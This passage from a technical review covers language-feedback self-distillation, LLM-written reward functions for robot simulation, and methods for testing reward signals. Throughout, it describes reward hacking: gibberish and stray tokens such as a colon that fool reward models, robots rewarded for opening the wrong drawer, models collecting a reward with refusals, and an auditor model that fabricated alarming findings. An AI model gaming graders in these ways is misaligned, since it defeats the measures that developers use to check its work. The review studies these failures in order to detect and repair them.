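The methods differ in how much damage a false critique can do. RLTF-SD scores the second answer, so it doesn't reinforce a wrong answer that a critique led to. SDPO moves the policy towards the self-teacher's predictions without checking whether they would produce a working program.

Models can accept criticism far too readily. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a chemistry model was told its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. It abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The model was prompted with this criticism rather than trained on it, but SDPO would train a model towards this kind of change in its answers.

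Feedback from the public is especially hard to check. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use a user's next message as feedback. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The method then assigns negative advantages to the words after "YES". Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9, and didn't lower any of the other scores they measured. The method therefore seems to tolerate ordinary noise, but it doesn't check whether a user is mistaken or deliberately trying to change the model's behaviour.

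Vague feedback can also make performance worse. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO got worse when it had raw feedback on a single attempt and no successful attempts to compare it with. Having the model first write an explanation of the failure fixed this. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model writing fast code for graphics processors scored 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without it. The reward already measured performance on a continuous scale, so the feedback may have added little. The scores also varied widely between runs.

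Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that the comment "This step is correct" tended to lower the probability of a correct step. The self-teacher raised the step's probability only when the feedback repeated it word for word. This suggests that the advantage partly measures how easily the model can copy a step from its prompt, not only how good the step is.

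### Feedback that gives away the answer

A full solution is the most informative feedback, but it may not match the policy's approach. Kara and Ersoy compared a reference solution with a critique that copied the model's correct steps and rewrote only the faulty ones. The self-teacher penalised nearly every token when given the reference solution, even in correct answers, because the solution used different wording and notation. The critique concentrated the penalties around the mistake. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The test set had only 30 problems, and the team also used it to select the best checkpoint for each method, so the critique's advantage over the reference solution is tentative.

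In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether self-teachers that receive worked solutions can find mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 64% of a set of hard problems when given the solutions, compared with 1% without them. But when asked whether partial answers were correct so far, self-teachers of three sizes identified only 13–25.5% of those that contained an error.

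The solutions also seemed to add little to training. Self-teachers given only the problem produced better students than those given solutions, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three sizes, although the first difference is within the margin of error. Qiu and Agarwal attribute the largest gains to the self-teacher running in an extended reasoning mode when the student didn't. Kara and Ersoy used the same pairing, so this could explain part of their lead over GRPO, though not the difference between their two kinds of feedback. The audit covers solutions in mathematics, not error messages from code.

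A self-teacher that has the answer also has little need to hesitate. On one chemistry question, a model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and got the answer wrong. The SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues present this as more efficient reasoning, but a policy without the answer may need those pauses to find its mistakes. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO's mathematics score fell to 0 within 20 steps with Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training, and attributes the drop to the suppression of words such as "wait" and "hmm". *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports similar damage in models that reason at length.

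Many of these studies use small Qwen models and short mathematics tests. Robert and Qader (2026) point out in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that one question on a 30-question competition is worth more than three percentage points, and that even random training signals can improve Qwen models' scores. Small gains from any of these methods therefore need to be confirmed with repeated runs and tests on other model families.

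### Can a model exploit a teacher that is itself?

SDPO's loss falls when the policy learns from the feedback, but it also falls when the feedback stops changing the self-teacher's predictions. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes a similar problem in distillation from a teacher that scores the student's own text. When a student repeats itself, the teacher starts to predict the repetition too. Sixteen repetitions reduced the measured disagreement between them by a factor of 63 without any improvement in the reasoning. The paper only conjectures that training causes such repetition. But SDPO's self-teacher also conditions on the policy's text, so a low loss isn't evidence that the text is good.

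Search agents show a similar problem. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports that feedback often improved an agent's searches while it was in the prompt, but training didn't reliably carry the improvement into the weights. The agents fell back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question, and the training signal weakened.

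The self-teacher can also deteriorate along with the policy. When Hübotter and colleagues always used the latest weights for the self-teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. The best accuracy was 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at the starting weights, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two slowly changing versions. Freezing the self-teacher prevents it from deteriorating, but *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that a passive teacher eventually can no longer help an improving student. It therefore also trains the teacher on the outcomes of attempts.

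*When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) compares schedules for updating a self-teacher in chemistry. Copying the policy into the self-teacher every 50 steps led to a collapse at step 189, and each later copy preserved the damage. Updating the self-teacher only after the reward had clearly risen avoided a collapse over 300 steps and reached a score of 0.806. Removing the reward condition from this version led to a collapse as well.

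The reward helps here because it comes from outside the model. A program stuck in a loop fails its tests no matter how closely the policy and self-teacher agree. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines the two signals for agents. It places each piece of feedback just before the turn it concerns, restricts distillation to that turn, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to retain and refine the new behaviour. However, when Hübotter and colleagues mixed GRPO's advantages into SDPO, accuracy rose for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but fell slightly for one with 8 billion.

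## Reward functions written and revised by language models

Feedback in words can change the reward function instead of the policy's weights. A language model writes the reward as a program, and a policy trains on it in a simulator. The language model then receives a report on the result and rewrites the program. The policy still receives a single number at every step, but the program that computes it changes between training runs.

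Researchers use language models to write and revise reward functions in order to replace slow manual work. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

### Eureka and what it depended on

Eureka, the system that established this loop, works as follows:

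1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the state variables, such as fingertip positions. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A separate policy trains on each candidate that runs without errors.
3. A fixed measure of success, the *fitness function*, scores each policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, with a report that lists the value of each reward term and the fitness score at several points in training. It then writes 16 new versions.

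Eureka runs its search five times per task, with five iterations in each run, and tries up to 400 reward functions in total. Feedback on each reward term matters because the fitness score alone doesn't show which part of a function failed. When Ma and colleagues left out the values of the individual terms, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Training a policy for every candidate reward function takes a lot of compute, but checking that the code runs doesn't show that the reward is correct. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, gives the example of a function that runs without errors but gets the direction of an axis wrong.

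Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average gain of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since the detailed results count 24 tasks on which Eureka did as well or better. The experts had designed the tasks themselves, and the training settings were tuned to suit their rewards. But Eureka could pick its best function from hundreds, and the review points out that comparing such a winner with a reward trained once hides the cost of the search. (Experts also discard many versions, which nobody counts.)

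Eureka needed access to the simulator's state, which a physical robot with only cameras doesn't have. It also needed a fitness function that accurately measured the desired behavior. For a simulated humanoid learning to run, Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic report with a person's comments on how each policy moved. In a study with 20 people, a large majority preferred the resulting gait, which was slightly slower, to the one produced using the automatic report.

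### Reward Design Agent: diagnosing a policy from its behaviour

A success rate may not show how a policy succeeds. In one task from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid has to walk behind a package and push it to a target. The benchmark counts an attempt as successful if the package comes within 10 cm of the target, even if the humanoid kicks or throws it there. Eureka's numerical reports give the language model little information to distinguish a throw from a push.

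Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds images of the agent's behaviour to the feedback used to revise the reward. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the package, and writes reward terms for them. After training, it examines images from three rollouts per candidate reward function, together with the values of the reward terms. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. The next round starts from the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 can reword one subtask, and then revises the code to fix the failure it found.

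Lee and colleagues publish a reward function for the package task and a revision. Simplified, and without the weights and most of the other terms, the first version contains:

```python
hands    = (left + right) / 2
forward  = speed_score * hands * behind_package
progress = 1 - tanh(distance_to_target / 3)
```

Here `left` and `right` rate from 0 to 1 how well each hand is placed. The robot crouched, leaned its torso against the package and pushed it close to the target that way. GPT-5 gave the hand subtask 0.5 because the contact was weak and uneven, and concluded that the rewards for moving the package outweighed the reward for using the hands. The revised version contains:

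```python
both     = min(left, right)
forward  = (1 - exp(-forward_speed)) * both
progress = exp(-distance_to_target) * both
```

Suppose the left hand scores 0.6 and the right hand 0. In the first version, the robot still gets 30% of the reward for forward speed and all of the reward for progress. In the revised version it gets neither, so the worse-placed hand acts as a gate. (The terms logged for the leaning robot have different names from those in the first version, so that rollout may come from another candidate in the same search.)

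Over the whole search, the package policy's alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, and the final policy pushed the package as instructed. Eureka's policy delivered the package in 95% of attempts but scored 0.28 on alignment.

The alignment scores come from GPT-4.1, which rated videos of the final policies against the instruction. These are the averages over 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks, with Eureka also using GPT-5 and the same training budget:

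| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Written by experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Much of RDA's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks comes from the basketball layup task. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's policy a perfect alignment score on this task, although the policy never succeeded. Eureka's policy scored 0.50 and succeeded a third of the time. Without this task, RDA averages 0.60 and Eureka averages 0.46.

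Most of RDA's improvement over Eureka comes from visual analysis of the rollouts. Lee and colleagues added RDA's components to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, package delivery and plugging in a charger. Adding the visual analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. They report that dividing the tasks into subtasks raised success further, to 1.00. But their full results list success rates of 1.00 and 0.67 for the complete system on these tasks, an average of 0.83, so the benefit of subtasks is doubtful.

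The search also takes a lot of compute. A tabletop task takes 20 to 40 GPU-hours and a humanoid task 240 to 360. Using fewer candidates reduces the compute, but success on those two tasks falls from 1.00 with eight candidates per round to 0.20 with one.

### Making better use of past attempts

Eureka builds only on the best candidate from each batch, so it can discard a weak function that was one change away from a good one. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every candidate in a tree, where each branch is a line of revisions. To decide which branch to extend, their system computes

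$$\hat{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ reflects the best results in the branch, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $N$ counts the visits to it. The language model supplies $v$, its own estimate of whether the function could train an expert policy, because early candidates often all score near zero.

The weight $\lambda$ falls during the search. For example, one branch might have $\hat{Q} = 0.8$ after 10 visits and another 0.6 after 2, with 12 visits to their parent. Without $v$, their scores are 1.09 and 1.24 when $\lambda$ is 0.4, so the search explores the less-visited branch. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the scores are 0.87 and 0.76, so the search returns to the branch with the higher $\hat{Q}$. The language model then changes the function's structure or weights, combines it with other good functions, reasons over its past revisions, or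 tries something deliberately different.

Gao and colleagues first tested RF-Agent on seven simulated tasks with 80 candidates each. On a scale where a bare success measure scores 0 and the expert-written reward scores 1, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00 when both used GPT-4o. One cabinet-opening task dominates these averages because the expert reward did so badly there. Without that task, the averages are 1.34 and 1.19. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini they are 1.25 and 0.83, so the tree seems to help a weaker model more. RF-Agent also did better than Eureka on most of ten harder tasks for two robot hands, with 512 candidates per task.

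Tree search still uses a fixed rule to choose which past attempts the language model reads. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) found that 79% of the candidates in one tree-search run never appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO (September 2026), instead gives a language-model agent the complete record of scores, training curves and error messages, including those of failed candidates. The agent searches this record with ordinary file tools, keeps its own notes and decides what to try next. A fixed schedule determines only when to refine the best function and when to start afresh.

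Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other methods on 19 tasks, using the same language model and the same number of candidates for each method. These are the average success rates on ten two-handed tasks with 128 candidates:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ARBO | 91.8% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| REvolve | 65.5% |
| R* | 64.0% |

Li and colleagues report a gain of 29.9% over the average of the other five methods. The gain over Eureka, the best of the five, is 16%. RF-Agent did worse than Eureka in this comparison, but Gao and colleagues found the reverse with a different language model and four times as many candidates. The ranking of search methods therefore depends heavily on the set-up.

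ARBO had its largest advantage in running a power grid, where feedback is sparse, and almost none in controlling traffic signals, where the measured delay gives feedback at every step. It reads about 177,000 tokens per candidate, compared with 3,900 for Eureka. Training a policy takes about an hour per candidate on the two-handed tasks, which makes the extra reading less important. ARBO also needs a capable language model, and its record contains only text, so it can miss a policy that scores well by moving unnaturally.

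### ROOT: behaviours that users describe

Some goals have no ready-made measure of success. A user may want a four-legged robot to trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together, but a reward for forward speed can produce a robot that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) searches for reward functions for such goals. Like RF-Agent, it keeps a tree of attempts, but each entry also includes a video model's description of how the policy moved and the lessons drawn from it.

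In ROOT, one language-model role proposes which earlier reward to revise and how, a second challenges the proposal, and a third decides. At the end, ROOT compares the written descriptions and returns the policy that best matches the request. Each candidate policy trains for 20 million to about 98 million simulation steps, depending on the task.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks against five other methods, including Eureka and two more systems that produce reward code, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards. Three video models that took no part in the search rated the results from 1 to 5. The team also computed scores from the simulator's state, which for the gaits below depend largely on whether the right feet touched the ground together or in the right order:

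| Method | Trot: rating | Trot: measured | Canter: rating | Canter: measured | Crab-crawl: rating | Crab-crawl: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 3.61 | 70.5% | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 2.78 | 0.8% | 2.56 | 1.8% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% | 2.72 | 67.8% | 2.72 | 65.2% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% | 2.22 | 1.4% | 3.67 | 32.3% |

ROOT's average rating across all seven tasks was 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the next best method. On three of the behaviours, people preferred ROOT's policies in only 51–63% of comparisons. The trot also transferred to a physical robot, which stepped with a steadier rhythm than under the manufacturer's controller.

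The record of past attempts seems to be essential. Without it, the average rating on three tasks fell from 3.98 to 2.80 and the average measured score fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. Removing the video feedback as well lowered them to 1.84 and 1.9%. The team didn't test removing only the video feedback.

### A flaw in the measure that picks the winner

All these loops optimize whatever measure is used to select among the candidates. Suppose each candidate has a 2% chance of training a policy that exploits a flaw in this measure. If the chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 128 candidates will do so. That candidate is likely to score well, so the search may select it and base later revisions on it, and a more efficient search would only find the flaw sooner.

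Replacing a success test with a model that rates the observed behaviour changes which flaws the search can exploit. The success test for package delivery counts a throw as a success. Models make different errors: GPT-4.1 gave full marks to a layup policy that never succeeded, and the video models rated the Language to Rewards trot 4.61 out of 5 when its measured score was 9.8%. Those ratings came from final evaluations, but RDA and ROOT use similar models during the search, and those models could make similar mistakes.

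The winning reward function may also have scored well by chance. ARBO scores each candidate after a single training run, and its 91.8% averages the best scores found during the search. Its power-grid score comes from 16 scenarios described as held out, but the search uses results on those scenarios to choose among candidates, so they are not an independent test of the winning reward.

The teams address different parts of this problem. Li and colleagues keep the scoring program where the agent cannot run or change it, which prevents tampering but can't correct a poor measure. Ma and colleagues and Gao and colleagues train several new policies on the winning function to check that its score wasn't luck. Lee and colleagues use GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 for the final ratings to reduce bias, though both models come from OpenAI. ROOT has the most thorough check, which combines separate video models,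 simulator measurements and human preferences. But these evaluations come after the search, so they can reveal a flaw but can't keep it from affecting the revisions.

People still have to provide a simulator with readable state variables and a way to recognise success, as they do when they replace a reward function with tests. They must also describe the task in enough detail. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. Their full description of the package task specifies both hands, firm contact and a smooth push. ROOT's instruction for a canter gives the order in which the legs should move. If a user leaves out such a detail, the reward code and the model that checks the videos may not require it.

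## How the reliability of a reward signal is tested

A search over reward functions tests each candidate by training a policy on it, which takes a lot of compute. Developers of reward models and judges therefore usually begin with tests that need less compute. They check whether the scores agree with labels on a fixed set of examples, and sometimes whether an attacker can find inputs that earn undeserved scores. Training a policy on the signal and then evaluating it by other means takes longer, but it can reveal failures that these first tests miss. Some researchers have also begun to test whether a trained policy pursues the task or its grader's approval.

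### Agreement with labels

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a prominent test of reward models for language models. A reward model does well if it scores the responses labelled as best above the alternatives. RoboRewardBench and Agent-RewardBench test reward models in a similar way, on robot videos and single agent steps respectively. These tests are quick, repeatable and good at exposing a weak reward model. A model that can't tell an open drawer from a shut one in stored videos is unlikely to do so during training.

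A reward model's high test score is limited evidence that it will train a good policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low error on the reward model's data does not guarantee low *regret*, the gap between the resulting policy's performance and the best possible. The error is averaged over the rollouts in the data, but training the policy changes which rollouts occur.

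Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a prompt, with true rewards between 0 and 1, and the data contains each once. A reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives a worthless one a score of 2. Its mean error is only 0.002, but a policy that maximises this reward will write the worthless response every time and earn a true reward of 0. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe the same mechanism in real systems, where strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that the grader's training data barely covered.

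The theorem shows that this can happen but not how often. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 studies by Sunghwan Kim and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as evidence that ranking accuracy on fixed examples only imperfectly predicts what happens after optimisation. Lee and colleagues' robot experiments look more encouraging, but they mostly compared versions of one model, which are probably easier to rank than unrelated models that make different kinds of mistakes. A benchmark therefore seems more useful for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing among good ones.

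### Inputs that earn undeserved scores

An adversarial test looks for the inputs on which a reward model is most wrong, instead of measuring its average error. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, ran such a test on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. They trained an attacking model to find text that this reward model scores highly, then compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts:

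| Response | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from one version of the attack | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from another version | 43.78 | 100% |

The high-scoring text consists of repeated fragments and scraps of different languages, which any reader would recognise as nonsense. The reward model gives random tokens low scores, so it can penalise some nonsense, but the attack found particular sequences that it scores far too highly.

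Ordinary training wouldn't necessarily end in gibberish. The attacking model had no penalty for drifting away from its starting behaviour, and a policy that begins by writing sensible answers would have to change a great deal to produce gibberish. Scoring errors on readable text are probably the more immediate danger, because a policy could easily find them by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding the word "Solution", or even a single colon, led language-model judges to give high scores regardless of the answer's quality.

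Adversarial tests are also hard to interpret when they find no flaws, because the attacker may have been weak or looked in the wrong place.

### Training on the signal and measuring something else

The most direct test of a reward signal is to train a policy on it and then grade the policy with a measure not used in training. Researchers have tested rubrics this way, with a panel of stronger judges doing the grading. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general sandbox for models that take images and text, in which researchers can vary the reward, model size and training algorithm.

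Their main task is to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on automatic rewards, and a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged the results. The simplest reward looks only at the form of the output and strongly favours refusals. A second one also checks for keywords from a reference answer. The table shows how often the judge classed a response as reward hacking, and how much the quality of responses changed on a scale from 0 to 10 compared with the model before reinforcement learning:

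| Training reward | Model size | Hacked responses | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 2 billion | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| Form only | 32 billion | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| Form and answer keywords | 2 billion | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| Form and answer keywords | 32 billion | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Larger models hacked the form-only reward less often, but training on it still made them worse. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of responses were worse than before training. Adding the keywords made the average change positive at every size.

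Adding information to the reward did not always help. A third reward also included a bonus for keywords that suggest the model has used evidence from the image. With this reward, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. A model can collect that bonus by naming plausible objects without relying on the image. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language judge, which reduced hacking. But that judge was the same model they used as the evaluator elsewhere in the study, so this result is weaker evidence than an improvement on an independent measure would be.

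Yao and colleagues also propose a statistic for finding failures that training has rewarded. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\bigl[\text{hacked} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{start}})\bigr]$$

where $y_{\text{RL}}$ is the trained model's response and $y_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's response to the same prompt. Say 40 of 100 trained responses are hacked. If 50 of the 100 earn more reward than before, and 30 of those are hacked, the rate is 60%. The gains in reward are then concentrated on bad responses. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings and conclude that training actively creates failures. The statistic alone doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't check whether the *starting* response was already hacked. A long, unjustified refusal might have become a short one that earns more. Comparing the judge's verdicts on both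 responses would settle the matter.

The choice of training algorithm also affects how often a model hacks its reward. As a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Hacking rates were 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the one with 8 billion parameters. GRPO was the slowest of the three to raise the reward in the smallest model, so some of its apparent resistance may reflect slower learning, and a reward that looks safe in a short test run may fail in a longer one.

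Training tests also catch unintended problems. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. Under those rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was more robust, but they also had to include harmless targets in training to keep false alarms rare.

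### When success and failure rise together

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the success rate of a policy trained on it rises during training. *CRITICHACK* shows that a reward can pass both checks while the policy learns to act on the wrong object.

In the main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle of several drawers by at least 54 mm. A *wrong-object failure* is an attempt in which it opens the upper drawer at least another 20 mm and doesn't complete the task. Before reinforcement learning, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues trained this policy on several rewards and used the simulator's own record of the drawers to classify the results. They also tested policies on a real robot arm, without training them further. The simulation columns give changes in percentage points, and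 the real-robot columns give rates over 120 trials:

| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | – | – |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | – | – |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

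All five Robometer runs raised both success and wrong-object failures, so measuring only the success rate would have missed the side effect. The completion reward raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures about the same, so the side effect comes from the Robometer reward and not from the task or the algorithm. The difference on the real robot is less precise, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points, but it is in the same direction.

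Robometer's developers published a recipe for learning on a robot that ends an attempt once Robometer's estimated chance of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. The developers had criticised RoboReward for rewarding robots that picked up the wrong object, but their own model has a similar weakness. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It evidently detects that a drawer is opening but not whether it is the drawer named in the instruction.

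The usual accuracy figure hides this. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 overall but only 0.539 between successes and wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average of two comparisons:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

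Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, which is 14.1 out of 82.8, or 0.17. The overall AUROC of 0.850 then implies an AUROC of about 0.91 for the other failures, in which the robot mostly achieves very little. If every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Most of the test consists of recognising that a robot has barely moved, which is easy.

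### Predicting what training will amplify

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The best policy then makes each rollout more or less likely according to its reward. If all rollouts with outcome $c$ have the same reward $r_c$, the new share of that outcome is

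$$p_{\text{new}}(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting share. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting and so stronger optimisation.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and fails in some other way in 69%. The reward model gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

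| Outcome | Starting share | Reward | Weight $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The reward model ranks success highest, yet wrong-drawer failures nearly double. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its reward exceeds the average, which is only 0.38 here because most attempts fail badly. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both score above that. This matches Luo and colleagues' results from training a second starting policy on Robometer, where 302 attempts across five runs changed from other failures to successes and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures.

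How far the training goes matters as well. The next table continues the example and adds a case in which the two top scores are swapped, so that the wrong drawer earns 0.8 and success 0.75:

| Strength of optimisation | Success scores higher: success | Success scores higher: wrong drawer | Wrong drawer scores higher: success | Wrong drawer scores higher: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
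| $\beta = 0.5$ | 34% | 25% | 31% | 28% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 66% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

In the swapped case, success more than doubles before it collapses, so a developer who stopped early would see only the improvement. When success scores higher in this example, very strong optimisation eventually removes the problem. But real rewards vary within each outcome, so optimisation could still favour a few wrong-drawer attempts with extremely high scores. With Robometer, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point.

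The right average for comparison depends on which outcomes the policy can substitute for one another. In a second task, a robot must stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube stands next to it. The starting policy chooses a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaces a correct one, and its reward should be compared with the average for correct stacks alone.

Robometer gives higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube is there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase only in the layout with the wrong cube in the favoured position. In that layout, wrong stacks had a mean score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% there and eliminated them in the two other layouts, where success reached 88% and 84%. One of those two layouts differed from the first only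 in having the cubes swapped. A developer who tested only that layout would have seen a high success rate, partly because of the same bias that makes the policy usually stack the wrong cube when the cubes trade positions.

This makes it possible to test a reward before training on it:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
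3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, so a person can label them from video if no simulator is available. Its predictions were correct in all nine main studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training. The ordinary accuracy figure was much less useful. In a simpler set of drawer experiments, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sources of random noise, the gap between wrong-object failures and the average correlated at 0.80 with the measured change in those failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at 0.10 with that change.

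The check is seriously limited because someone has to think of a failure before labelling it. If nobody had considered the upper drawer, those attempts would have counted as ordinary failures with oddly high scores. Watching the highest-scoring failures might be a good way to find such categories. Training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never shows, so Luo and colleagues call the formula only a first approximation when training adjusts the whole policy. Their evidence covers two simulated tasks, one of which they also tried on a robot.

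### Repairing the reward by putting objects back

If a reward fails the check, training more gently only slows the damage. Luo and colleagues instead remove the credit a robot gets for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they copy the simulator's state, return every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and render the images again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new images show no progress.

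Repairing the reward lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures on the starting policy's drawer attempts from 0.61 to 0.19. This was below the new average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own completion signal. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong stacks remained. On the real robot, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

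Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Setting the reward to zero whenever another object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers and would lose their reward too.

The repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can reset single objects. It also hides side effects from Robometer. If a robot knocks over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the glass is standing again in the images Robometer receives. This didn't cause trouble in the drawer task, where the robot opened the upper drawer no more often under the repaired reward than under the completion reward. In a kitchen, a designer would probably want a separate limit on damage to other objects.

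### Whether a policy pursues the task or the grader

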